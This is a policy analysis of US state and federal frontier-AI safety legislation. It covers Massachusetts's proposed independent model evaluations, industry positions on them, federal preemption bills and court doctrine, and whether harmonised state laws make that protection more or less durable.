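Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, told Ryan that inconsistency "doesn't mean safer. It just means confusion." He compared Illinois's audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts evaluations to taking the engine apart and putting it back together every few months. OpenAI also warns that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that could protect against the dangers legislators fear. Google sides with OpenAI in the dispute, according to The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

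Fowler's comparison is fair about how much deeper the evaluations go, but unlike a car with its engine taken apart, a model would stay on sale while evaluators examined it. The text also gives little support to the claim about slower releases. Evaluations follow a set schedule, and no provision makes a developer wait for one before releasing a model. They could slow a release indirectly, by taking up safety staff's time or making a company nervous about a bad public finding. OpenAI's own federal plan, which requires evaluation before release, would be more likely to delay a cybersecurity model, at least until CAISI's deadline passed.

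The argument about expertise is harder to answer. Private evaluators would test the models, so Massachusetts officials wouldn't need to become experts in nuclear weapons. But the evaluators would generally lack access to classified information too, and some of the most serious dangers involve information that governments keep secret. The science of evaluation is also immature. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) notes that outside assessors can reduce conflicts of interest and add expertise, but that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what their makers intend.

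The schedule in Senator Rush's amendment makes this worse. Evaluations would begin on January 1, 2027, or 180 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later. The attorney general would have a year from the act's effective date to prepare a plan for the evaluation industry, including standards for who may evaluate. The first evaluators could therefore finish their work before those standards exist.

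### The case for them

Finegold agrees with OpenAI that regulation should be federal. At an event in Boston on September 29, he said that states should not have to pursue AI legislation but that "the federal government is not doing anything". He promised that states would keep acting until there was a federal law (Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). He also argued that Massachusetts could have a strong AI economy and adequate guardrails.

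Brian Peters, who runs Anthropic's government affairs in North America, said at the same event that AI companies "should not be grading their own homework". He wanted an independent evaluator to verify a company's safety claims and a government with the power to act on the result. The Massachusetts bill would provide for an independent evaluator but give the state little power to act on the findings, beyond suing over violations of the act.

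A company can pass Illinois's audit with careless danger thresholds, and the homework argument is strongest on this point. Imperfect tests do not defeat the argument, because developers already use them to decide what to release. An outsider with the same tools and no product to sell can at least report where the evidence is weak.

New York has taken a different approach to testing. In November 2026, it announced a state-backed research center at Binghamton University that will study and test AI systems, according to Slashdot's *New York Launches Nation's First State AI Testing Program* (2026). Whether or not Massachusetts passes its bill, states are taking on technical work that Lehane thinks they should leave to federal experts.

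### Conflict, duplication or a stricter rule

The table takes a large developer that already complies with the California, New York and Illinois laws and compares what Massachusetts would add.

| Massachusetts provision | Closest existing rule | Effect on the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million | All three states | Duplicate |
| Transparency reports | All three states | Duplicate |
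| Detailed safety framework | New York | Duplicate, with one new topic |
| Whistleblower protections | California and Illinois | Largely duplicate |
| Annual audit | Illinois, from 2028 | Largely duplicate, but starts earlier |
| Incident reports within 15 days | 72 hours in New York and Illinois | Looser deadline |
| Reports of weight theft before any harm | None | Stricter |
| Public risk report every 180 days | None | Stricter |
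| Independent evaluation every 120 days | None | Stricter |

None of these provisions would make a developer break another state's law. The public risk report is the most likely source of conflict, because it could reveal something that another law requires the company to keep secret. But the bill lets companies redact whatever they must to comply with federal or state law.

The evaluation duty, like Illinois's audit, would mainly add to the cost of regulation itself and add little to the cost of differences between state laws. If each evaluation used about $400,000 worth of model access, as METR's Hugging Face investigation did, four a year would cost $1.6 million before staff costs, or 0.32% of revenue for a company just above the threshold. Most of the added expense that Fowler attributes to inconsistency would remain even if every state adopted the same rule.

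OpenAI's complaint does apply to two parts of the bill. Developers could meet the incident-reporting requirement by complying with an equivalent federal rule, but the bill has no similar clause for evaluations. If CAISI tested a model thoroughly in March, the developer would still need an independent evaluation on Massachusetts's schedule. The bill would also have the attorney general explore licensing evaluators, which could add to the differences between states' rules on who may check a developer. Massachusetts could solve most of both problems, while still requiring evaluations, by adding a clause that accepts equivalent evaluations done for other governments and evaluators those governments have approved.

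The worry about small companies applies better to a different part of Section 164, a second chapter that would require any business using a chatbot to tell people they are not talking to a human. That duty has no revenue threshold, so it would reach a restaurant with an automated booking assistant. But it is cheap to obey, and businesses could probably use the same sentence for similar notices in other states.

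### What the companies stand to gain

Both companies have commercial reasons for their positions. Politico points out that the laws OpenAI favors would give it a stable set of rules with relatively few penalties and little new liability. A limit on what states require would also protect its freedom to release models quickly and decide how to describe their dangers. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, helps fund Leading the Future, a network of political committees that has spent well over $1 million against the congressional campaign of the RAISE Act's lead sponsor. Committees backed by Meta and Google spent $10.7 million on ten California legislative races.

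Anthropic has an interest in strict rules that its rivals must also follow. When outsiders publish comparable findings about every large developer, a company that wants customers to see it as careful benefits if its own findings are good. If it already spends heavily on testing, the law also imposes some of that cost on competitors that do not. Anthropic sponsored the event where Finegold and Peters spoke. Its employees gave more than $64,000 to Massachusetts candidates and political committees as lawmakers weighed the new rules, according to *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026). The company itself did not make these donations, and the sum is small compared with what the industry's committees have spent elsewhere, but legislators could reasonably take both the sponsorship and the donations into account.

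These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims against the text, but they don't settle who is right. Anthropic would have to pay for the evaluations and could suffer from a bad one. OpenAI had supported Illinois's audits, which also cost it money. The disagreement probably reflects both what each company sincerely believes about regulation and what it expects to gain, but outsiders can't measure how much each contributes.

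### The bill in December 2026

Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Beacon Hill Roll Call, July 6-10* (2026) records that the House passed its own economic development bill 148–2 in July. The bill had no frontier AI provisions, although a representative had offered a similar chapter on frontier models in the Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562*. The Massachusetts Taxpayers Foundation (2026) lists AI transparency among the policies that only the Senate included.

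On July 30 the two chambers sent the bill to a conference committee of three senators and three representatives, who must agree on a single text. Finegold, who supports the AI provisions, is one of the six. But the provisions are a small part of a large package, and the negotiators could trade them for something unrelated to AI. New legislative rules let the chambers vote on such compromises after July 31, which used to be the hard deadline (Healy, 2026, *July 31 isn't the hard deadline anymore*).

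The session ends on January 5, 2027, and bills not finished by then die. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the talks were still under way on December 3. Aaron Michlewitz, the House's lead budget writer and one of the negotiators, said lawmakers might not finish all 12 bills then in conference. His Senate counterpart, Michael Rodrigues, was optimistic.

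Governor Maura Healey would also have to sign the final bill. She left the AI rules out of her original economic development bill, and Ryan reports that she is trying to attract AI companies and keep startup founders from leaving the state. Lehane said the same concerns had made the governors of California and New York receptive to OpenAI.

If the negotiators keep the evaluations, they will probably have to change the dates. Senator Rush's amendment has the evaluations begin on January 1, but a bill passed on the last day of the session would become law after that. Companies would then have 180 days to publish their first risk reports, so the first evaluations could fall due before there were any reports to review.

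## Federal attempts to replace state laws

While states copied and amended each other's laws, opponents of those laws took the patchwork objection to the federal government. They have tried to stop states from enforcing AI laws at all, to sue states or withhold money from them, and to pass a federal statute that would replace some state AI laws. By early December 2026, Congress had passed no such statute, and the newest bills would leave stronger state laws in place.

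### The ten-year moratorium

The broadest attempt was a moratorium in the House version of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, President Trump's tax and spending law. Section 43201(c), which Hung quotes, would have barred states and localities for ten years from enforcing any law regulating AI models or automated decision systems. It exempted laws that helped companies deploy AI and general laws that treat AI like any other technology. The moratorium differed from ordinary preemption because it contained no federal rule for a local law to conflict with, a difference Hung illustrates with a Portland city ordinance.

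Supporters of the moratorium relied on bill counts. In the title of a Lawfare article, Kevin Frazier and Adam Thierer put the number of state bills at 1,000 and urged Congress to get serious about preemption (cited by Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2025, an advocacy group that favors AI regulation). Most of those bills would not have imposed requirements on private companies. The moratorium would also have applied to state laws whether or not they matched, so a state that copied California's law word for word would have lost its law too.

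Opponents pointed to particular laws they would lose. In a letter published by Rep. Doris Matsui's office, California's House Democrats mentioned state rules on disclosing training data and on using AI to communicate with patients. They noted that both Republicans and Democrats had led such work in the states.

The Senate's rules for budget bills require each provision to affect federal spending or revenue, so Senator Ted Cruz rewrote the moratorium as a condition on federal broadband money. A late compromise would have shortened the moratorium to five years and protected some child safety laws, but it collapsed when Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, withdrew her support. On July 1, 2025, senators voted 99–1 to strike the moratorium, as Alvarez (2025) recounts in a report for the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank.

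That vote makes the opposition to preemption look stronger than it was. Once the compromise had failed, senators who supported a moratorium had little reason to defend it, and Cruz himself voted to remove it. But Republican governors and attorneys general had also objected, so party loyalty alone could not pass a ban that offered nothing in return. House Republican leaders considered trying again that November through the annual defense bill, according to Alvarez, and Trump publicly supported the idea. Congress left preemption out of that bill as well.

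### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to act against state AI laws without waiting for Congress. A president cannot repeal a state law by executive order, so the order relied on lawsuits, federal funding and agencies' existing powers.

The executive order told the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court, including on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. The Commerce Department was to identify state laws it considered onerous. States with such laws could lose whatever money they had left over from a $42 billion federal broadband program after paying for networks. Other agencies were to consider whether they could attach similar conditions to their grants.

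The funding conditions could influence a legislature even if no agency withheld any money, because a rural state may value broadband funding more than an AI law that affects a few distant companies. The conditions are also legally vulnerable, because the Constitution gives Congress control over spending and an agency can add a condition to a grant only if Congress has authorized it. A state that kept its law could argue that Congress created the program to build internet connections and had declined, 99–1, to tie the money to AI policy.

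The order also asked the president's advisers to draft a federal law that would preempt conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, data center infrastructure and government purchasing of AI.

### The objection in constitutional form

When the task force or a company claims that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, it relies on the dormant Commerce Clause. The Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce among the states, and courts have inferred that states may not burden that commerce too heavily, even when Congress has passed no law on the subject.

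Courts are strictest with laws that favor a state's own businesses over those from other states. The frontier laws are hard to attack on this ground because they treat developers the same wherever they are based, and most of the companies subject to California's law are Californian.

A law that treats everyone alike faces an easier test, which the Supreme Court set out in *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970). Courts should uphold an evenhanded law with a legitimate local purpose unless the burden on interstate commerce is "clearly excessive in relation to the putative local benefits". In that case, Arizona had ordered a grower to pack its cantaloupes in Arizona so that the boxes would carry the state's name. The grower already packed them just across the border in California and would have had to build a plant costing about $200,000. The Court ruled for the grower because Arizona's interest in the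 reputation of its melons did not justify that cost.

*National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023) made such challenges harder to win. California had banned the sale of pork from pigs kept in very small pens, wherever the pigs were raised. California imports almost all of its pork, so producers argued that the state was in effect setting farming rules for Iowa and North Carolina. The Supreme Court rejected the idea that large effects in other states automatically make a state law invalid.

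The producers also lost under the *Pike* test, by 5–4, but the majority disagreed on why. Some of the five thought the producers had not shown a substantial burden on interstate commerce. Others thought judges had no way to weigh a company's costs against voters' moral objections to cruelty. Most of the justices still accept the balancing test, so someone could use it to challenge an AI law, but they would need strong evidence of the burden.

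The Chamber of Commerce's complaint that companies everywhere must follow the most restrictive state's law is very close to the argument that the pork producers made and lost. A developer would have a stronger case with evidence that complying with several states' laws at once is unusually costly. Little such evidence exists for AI, and a court would also have to weigh the laws' benefits.

A direct contradiction between state laws would be much stronger evidence. In *Bibb v. Navajo Freight Lines* (1959), Illinois required trucks to have curved mudguards, while Arkansas required straight ones. A driver crossing from one state to the other would have had to stop and change them, and the Supreme Court struck down the Illinois rule. No two AI laws are known to conflict this way. Harmonization therefore also helps states in court, because each definition that California, New York and Illinois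 share leaves a challenger one fewer difference to cite as a burden.

The same clause that limits the states also lets Congress replace their laws, even if those laws match.

### The case against Colorado's law

The first major court test involved Colorado's 2024 law on high-risk AI. Elon Musk's company xAI sued the state's attorney general in federal court in April 2026, about two months before the law was due to take effect.

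In addition to the commerce argument, the company argued that the law would compel speech, in violation of the First Amendment, by making the company change what its Grok models produce. It also claimed that the law was too vague to follow and regulated conduct outside Colorado.

The Justice Department joined the case on April 24 with an equal protection argument unrelated to the patchwork objection. Colorado's law required companies to guard against unintended discriminatory effects, but its definition of algorithmic discrimination excluded the use of AI to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The department argued that these provisions pushed companies to treat people differently by race and sex.

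The court paused enforcement three days later but had not decided any of the claims when the legislature repealed the law in May. The case therefore provides little evidence about whether a state AI law can survive a *Pike* challenge.

The result is also a poor guide to how the frontier laws would fare in court, because the duty to publish a safety framework does not depend on how a model treats applicants of different races. A developer could still argue that publication duties compel speech. But courts have long let governments require some factual disclosures from businesses, and a developer that already publishes its safety policies would have trouble showing much harm.

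### The White House and Utah's bill

In February 2026 the White House opposed HB 286, a Utah bill much closer to the frontier laws. Its sponsor was Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who had worked at Google. The bill would have required the largest developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risks, as California does, and plans for protecting children. It would also have protected whistleblowers.

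The White House told a leader of the Utah Senate in a short memo that it was categorically opposed to the bill and that the bill was unfixable. The bill did not pass before the session ended in March.

An opponent who mainly wanted uniformity could have asked Fiefia to remove the parts that differed from California's law. Calling the bill unfixable implies that no such amendment would save it. The White House's position also fits poorly with the child safety exemption in its executive order from two months earlier. However, that exemption concerned what Congress should preempt, and HB 286 covered much more than child safety.

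One memo does not prove that matching text never satisfies federal opponents. Utah's bill was not an exact copy, and officials may have feared that a law from a Republican state would make state regulation respectable in other Republican states. But a legislator could reasonably conclude that harmonizing would answer companies' complaints about differing definitions without ending the administration's opposition.

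On March 20, 2026, the White House published its recommendations for a federal law, objecting to the patchwork of state laws on grounds of both cost and jurisdiction. It advised Congress to replace unduly burdensome state laws with one light national standard. It said states should not regulate AI development, because that development is inherently interstate and bears on national security, and should not penalize developers when someone else uses a model to break the law. States would keep control over general consumer protection, zoning and their own use of AI. The White House also opposed creating a new federal body to write AI rules.

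On that view, identical state laws on frontier models would still be illegitimate, because the objection is to states making these laws instead of the federal government. The national security argument has some merit, since a state's law can affect federal negotiations with other countries. But it is a weaker reason to oppose publication requirements, which leave the federal government free to set its own safety rules.

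The March document became a template for bills in Congress, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations*. But the administration has since moved toward closer oversight. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

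### The June 2026 draft

On June 4, 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered federal safety duties in exchange for preemption. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, contrasts the draft with the moratorium Obernolte supported in 2025, which would have replaced state AI laws with "essentially nothing".

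Under Section 121 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), no state could "establish, continue in effect, or enforce" a law "specifically regulating the development" of any AI model. The section made three exceptions. States could keep laws of general applicability and common-law remedies, such as suits over defective products. They could regulate what happens when a company releases a model or afterward. They could also use the powers the act gave them, including having state attorneys general sue developers for violating the federal audit rules.

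Some of the federal duties were stricter than the states'. The draft counted unauthorized access to a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if nobody was hurt. Licensed outside organizations would have judged whether a large developer's safeguards were adequate, which goes beyond Illinois's audit.

*Frequently Asked Questions* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, describes the federal draft as "federalizing" the California, New York and Illinois frontier laws, meaning that it would make their main standards national. It lists two other California laws as preempted. One requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and the draft has no equivalent requirement. The other requires large companies to mark AI-generated images, audio and video. The draft would preempt that law only in part and has only voluntary standards to replace it.

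The exceptions are less clear than this explanation suggests. California requires a transparency report when a developer releases a new model. That could count as a rule on deployment, which the draft preserved, or as a rule on development, which it preempted. A duty to report an accident involving a model already on sale looks even more like a post-deployment rule. California could have argued that parts of SB 53 survived, and companies might have spent years in court finding out which parts, prolonging the uncertainty the bill was meant to end.

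Section 121 would have expired three years after enactment unless Congress renewed it. If it expired, states could presumably have enforced their old laws again. The section on outside verification had the same time limit, so if Congress did nothing, the federal check on developers would have ended on the same day as preemption.

Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that Trahan had already drawn significant criticism over preemption. The sponsors also faced resistance from the White House, which was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026). The Institute for Law & AI thought Congress should not pass the draft as written, but it thought a similar bill with narrower preemption and stronger federal powers would be an excellent first step.

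### The FRONTIER Act of July 2026

The sponsors' next version, the FRONTIER Act, would preempt state laws on a narrower subject, and the preemption would not expire. They introduced it on July 23, 2026, and the House referred it to two committees the same day (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). Representative Scott Peters, a California Democrat, said the bill offered clear, uniform standards "instead of a fifty-state patchwork" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026).

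Section 9 of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would stop states from adopting or enforcing requirements that impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and evaluations, or incident reporting. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases. The bill would therefore leave California's laws on training data and watermarks in place, except where they concern catastrophic risk.

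The ambiguity of the word "new" is a serious problem. It could mean duties that a state imposes after the federal act becomes law, in which case SB 53, the RAISE Act and the Illinois law would all survive. It could also mean duties that go beyond the federal ones, so a state could keep a law that matched the federal text but not add to it. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the clause as aimed at statutes such as those three, which suggests a third reading in which the clause also displaces existing state duties. Courts give more weight to a statute's words than to a sponsor's summary, so the three states would have had a reasonable case for keeping their laws.

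Massachusetts would have had no such argument. The day after Trahan introduced her bill, the state Senate voted to require independent evaluations of frontier models, which is an entirely new duty. Section 9 of Trahan's bill names both evaluation by outsiders and requirements that a developer give them access to a model. The bill would therefore have blocked the strictest frontier rule in the state she represents.

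The list of three areas oddly omits limits on releasing a model. As written, the clause bars a state from requiring a report about a dangerous model but does not clearly bar the state from banning the model. New York could therefore argue that it was free to pass the release ban that Governor Hochul had removed from the RAISE Act. A company would answer that such a ban interferes with the federal system, under which the Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the company might win.

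The federal duties would also have covered different companies. The act's safety framework and annual compliance audit would have applied to developers with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years. A developer with $600 million in revenue and $700 million in spending must publish a framework under California's law but would not have had to under the federal one. If Section 9 displaced California's duty, that developer would have had no duty to publish a framework. A startup with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending has basic duties under state law but would have needed a framework and audits under federal law.

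In reactions collected by Capitol Releases, Nat Purser of AVERI, which works on AI auditing, praised the bill's narrower preemption and strong auditing provisions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. California's and Illinois's whistleblower rules would probably have survived, since Section 9 does not list that subject.

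### The clauses compared

News accounts of three-year preemption describe the June draft. The July bill put no time limit on preemption, and Trahan had revised it again by December. Hashim and colleagues report that none of the three leading bills, which are Trahan's revision, the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft, would preempt stronger state laws. They call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable".

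| Proposal and date | State laws it would displace | Time limit on preemption | What would replace them |
|---|---|---|---|
| House moratorium, May 2025 | Most laws specific to AI | Ten years | Nothing |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Laws specifically on model development | Three years | Safety frameworks, audits and outside assessments |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | "New" duties on risk disclosure, outside checks and incident reports | None | Similar duties, plus emergency orders against dangerous models |
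| Revised FRONTIER Act, by December 2026 | No stronger state laws | Not applicable | Outside assessments and power to block models, but no binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act, by December 2026 | No stronger state laws | Not applicable | Federal approval before a model's release |
| SAFE AI Act draft, by December 2026 | No stronger state laws | Not applicable | Binding standards and government evaluators inside companies |

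Other proposals would still displace state law. A summary from the office of Sen. Marsha Blackburn, who helped defeat the 2025 moratorium, describes a bill that would preempt state rules on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. The bill would also require these developers to follow risk protocols and report regularly to the Department of Homeland Security. OpenAI's June blueprint also combined federal duties with preemption.

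The June and July bills targeted the wrong laws if the goal was to reduce the cost of differences between state laws. They would have replaced the state laws on frontier AI, which already nearly match, and kept the state rules on chatbots, hiring tools and lending, which differ far more.

The sponsors could defend their choice by citing the national market for models and the federal government's expertise on weapons and cyberattacks. Both are good reasons for a national rule on frontier models, but neither depends on the extra cost of complying with all the state laws.

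### A federal floor or a federal ceiling

If Congress sets national duties, it must decide whether states may exceed them. If the federal duties are only a floor, Illinois could keep its audit and Massachusetts could add its evaluations, but a ceiling would prevent both.

Supporters of a ceiling want companies to be able to plan around one standard. If states can always add duties, a developer that accepts a federal law may still face a stricter state law a year later. In Obernolte's announcement, Trahan described the FRONTIER Act as giving developers "a single, clear national standard to build on". A ceiling also gives lawmakers something to offer companies in exchange for accepting federal duties they would otherwise resist.

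Supporters of a federal floor, a minimum standard that states could exceed, worry that Congress would replace strong state laws with weaker federal ones. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and dozens of other groups warned Senate leaders against this in a letter on September 16, after a summer of incidents involving AI agents. They asked for a strong floor, binding government safety standards and mandatory independent evaluations. The signers ranged from Public Citizen, a consumer group on the left, to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies.

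A federal floor would leave some of the patchwork in place, and the cost to companies would depend on what states added. If the federal law supplied the definitions and the incident report form, a state could require an extra evaluation without making developers learn a second set of terms. Congress could also have states accept federal reports as satisfying their own rules, as California and New York already do for incidents. Companies would then mostly pay for the extra protections a state chose, and would have less reason to complain about needless differences.

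On December 1, 2026, Fiefia debated the issue on a Broadband Breakfast panel with Alan Butler of EPIC and Matt Schruers of CCIA. CCIA had repeated its call for a consistent national approach that day.

A federal ceiling on state AI laws has become politically harder to pass since the summer. Trahan is still talking with Obernolte, according to Hashim and colleagues, but Obernolte has not formally joined the version that spares stronger state laws. Of the three leading bills, only the SAFE AI Act draft has a Republican backer, Representative Celeste Maloy of Utah. Wider Republican support may therefore still require preemption.

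Hashim and Irwin (2026) reported in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* that some Democrats feared in October that Republicans would push through their own bill between the November elections and the start of the new Congress. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027. Any of these bills not enacted by then will expire, and its supporters will have to reintroduce it in a Congress that Democrats control.

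## Whether matching laws strengthen or weaken the state hedge

Until Congress passes a frontier AI law, the California, New York and Illinois statutes are Americans' main legal protection if federal safety policy is weak or a president reverses it. To work as a hedge, they have to survive lawsuits, federal preemption and changes of mind in their own legislatures, and their requirements have to be worth keeping. Making the laws match can improve their chances of survival while lowering what they require, so even people who favor strict AI rules can reasonably disagree about whether to do it.

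### Why matching could strengthen the hedge

Matching state laws weaken the most practical argument for preemption, that companies cannot follow many different rules at once. The Carnegie Endowment argued in February 2026 that the California and New York laws overlap so heavily that developers did not yet face the large extra burden supporters of preemption had predicted.

The Center for Data Innovation's *New York's AI Safety Law Claims National Alignment but Delivers Fragmentation* (2026) disputes this. The center, a think tank affiliated with the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, argues that a law nearly identical to California's still means duplicate filings and slightly different oversight of the same risks. A second state office does require a second filing, but companies can send the same incident report to both states, so the extra work is small.

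Matching also lets several attorneys general enforce the same duties. In privacy law, Morgan Lewis' *State AGs Take the Lead on Privacy Enforcement as Federal Action Stalls* (2025) describes state statutes and their enforcers as setting the standard for businesses nationwide. Extra enforcers are especially useful for the frontier laws because none of the three lets private individuals sue over its main duties, as Crowell & Moring point out. If a developer broke a promise in its safety framework and California's attorney general lacked the staff or the will to act, New York's could sue over the same document.

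Matching laws would also make repeal in one state matter less. If California repealed SB 53, large developers would still have to publish safety frameworks for New York, and people in California could read them. By contrast, only Colorado enacted the shared text on high-risk AI, so when it repealed its law, no state still imposed that text's duty to guard against unintended discrimination.

Finally, a shared text gives Congress something to adopt. The Carnegie Endowment suggested in July 2025 that states converging on similar principles could lay the groundwork for broader standards. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a report from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, calls the state laws "a strategic asset" for the federal government and notes that the House draft of June 2026 had the same core elements. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human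 Rights expects that either a patchwork or a de facto national standard would eventually push Congress to pass a strong law.

Congress can adopt a text as a floor or a ceiling, and the June draft would have used it as a temporary ceiling. A shared text makes federal legislation easier to write, but it doesn't protect a state's right to go further.

### Why matching could weaken it

CSIS also provides much of the case against matching. It finds that state frontier bills tend to lose their most controversial provisions and grow more alike as they move through legislatures. It suggests that SB 53 had a "lock-in effect", with bills in New York and Massachusetts quickly moving toward California's modest text once it was settled. CSIS calls the measures that survived "the minimum common denominator" acceptable to everyone involved.

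That minimum may be too low, because making a weak company policy a legal duty makes it harder to abandon but doesn't improve it. CSIS cites a rating by SaferAI, a group that assesses how AI companies manage risk, in which the best company scored 34%. It also cites a 2025 index from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks, which found that only three of seven firms reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks.

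The shared text lets companies decide how widely to release a model. In April 2026, Anthropic gave only selected organizations access to its Mythos model because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. CSIS argues that no authority could have compelled that decision, and that another company might have chosen differently. The release ban that New York gave up could have applied in such a case, at least if the state had shown that a wider release created an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

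The evidence for lock-in has weakened since CSIS finished its analysis in June 2026. Illinois enacted an audit requirement in July, and later that month the Massachusetts Senate voted for independent evaluations. Terms.Law (2026), a lawyer's blog, calls state lawmaking a ratchet because it moved from self-reporting to third-party audits in about ten months. Three enacted laws are too few to show whether lock-in or a ratchet is the better description. States have also strengthened the enacted requirements only once so far, with the support of two of the largest developers.

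Industry presses later states not to exceed the template. Assemblymember Alex Bores said that some in industry had tried to present SB 53 as a ceiling, according to Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025), and OpenAI has warned of "policy creep".

OpenAI does support some additions, though. Forkast reports that the company later endorsed more California bills as part of its reverse federalism strategy, including AB 1864, which deals with AI-driven biological threats. Such endorsements allow the template to expand, but they concentrate decisions about it in the state where most of the companies are based.

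If later states follow the template, everyone also learns less. When all three states define a large developer by revenue, nobody finds out whether New York's original test, based on spending on computing, would have covered a dangerous company sooner. A mistake in the shared definition would leave the same gap in every state that uses it.

Shared wording creates a legal risk as well. If a court decided that requiring a safety framework was unconstitutional compelled speech, its reasoning would apply to all three laws. But California, New York and Illinois are in different federal circuits, so an appeals court that struck down one law would not bind the courts hearing challenges to the other two. Only the Supreme Court could settle the question for all three. Small differences, such as New York's limit to models with a connection to the state, can also protect a law copied from another state's.

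Congress can displace all the state laws at once, whether or not they match, as the 2025 moratorium would have done. Matching creates an extra risk mainly when a federal bill is narrow. For example, a clause that lists disclosure, audits and incident reports would displace those duties in three matching state laws, but might miss an unusual rule that only one state had.

### Three laws with a 30% risk each

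Shared risk can make it much more likely that courts strike down every law. Suppose, for illustration, that each of three state laws has a 30% chance of being struck down. If the risks are independent, the chance of losing all three is 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%. If courts will strike down either all three or none, the chance is 30%.

On average, 2.1 laws survive in either case, but the chance of losing all of them differs. For frontier laws, that chance matters more than the average, because even one surviving law would keep developers' safety frameworks public.

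The real risk is probably between these extremes. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a Supreme Court ruling that defeats all three laws, and that without such a ruling each law has an independent 22.2% chance of falling. Each law's total risk is still 30%, but the chance that all three fall is about 11%.

The table also includes the strength of the duties. Strict laws provide 100 points of protection if at least one survives, and weaker laws provide 60. The last column multiplies the points by the chance that at least one law survives. These numbers are invented too.

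| Invented case | Chance that all three fall | Protection if one survives | Expected protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different laws, strict duties, independent risks | 2.7% | 100 | 97.3 |
| Matching laws, strict duties, partly shared risk | 11% | 100 | 89 |
| Matching laws, strict duties, fully shared risk | 30% | 100 | 70 |
| Matching laws, weaker duties, partly shared risk | 11% | 60 | 53.4 |
| Matching laws, weaker duties, fully shared risk | 30% | 60 | 42 |

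Moving from different laws to matching ones with partly shared risk loses about 8 points. Weakening the duties then removes about 36 more. Even if the weaker laws were certain to survive, they would provide only 60 points, which is less than strict laws would provide with a 30% chance of all falling together.

Matching could also lower the 30% risk by weakening a dormant Commerce Clause challenge. If the fully shared risk fell to 15%, strict laws would provide 85 points and weaker ones 51, so the duties would still matter more than the legal risk.

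The table assumes that the strict laws pass, but governors can veto them. Suppose all three governors were certain to sign the weaker text, while the strict text had a 50% chance of becoming law in all three states and would otherwise fail in all three. With fully shared risk, the strict text would be worth half of 70, or 35 points, and the weaker text 42. On these numbers, supporters of strict rules should accept the weaker text if they think the strict one has less than a 60% chance of passing. New York's sponsors faced a similar choice when Hochul reportedly threatened a veto.

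### State privacy laws and industry's preferred template

Privacy law is a useful precedent because states have been copying each other's statutes for years. California passed the first comprehensive state privacy law in 2018. Technology companies then worked to weaken a bill in Washington state. That bill failed in 2019, but the companies recommended it in other states. According to *State of Privacy 2025*, a report by the advocacy groups EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund, an Amazon lobbyist gave a Virginia legislator a bill based on the Washington one. Virginia enacted it in 2021. Issue One's *Laboratories of Capture*, a study of seven states, also identifies Virginia's law as industry's preferred template.

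Utah passed a version of Virginia's law in 2022, followed by Indiana, Iowa and Tennessee in 2023 and Kentucky and Nebraska in 2024. Connecticut passed a somewhat stronger version in 2022, and lobbyists promoted it in Democratic states. By June 2026, 22 states had comprehensive privacy laws.

EPIC and U.S. PIRG Education Fund gave California's law 69 points, the highest score, and Virginia's 11. Legislators from both parties described industry pressure to weaken bills. Montana senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican, said in The Record's *In patchwork of state privacy legislation, tech lobby sees a single battlefield* that he chose the Connecticut text after learning that a lobbyist had recommended it unchanged in Maryland. He said industry representatives then tried to weaken it in Montana. If his account is right, the companies they represented wanted weaker duties more than matching laws.

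The privacy laws still partly worked as a hedge. Congress passed no comprehensive law, but residents of many states gained rights to see and delete their data, and attorneys general gained new laws to enforce. California also kept its stricter law, which Foley & Lardner's *The Compliance Tightrope* still describes as the most demanding in nearly every respect.

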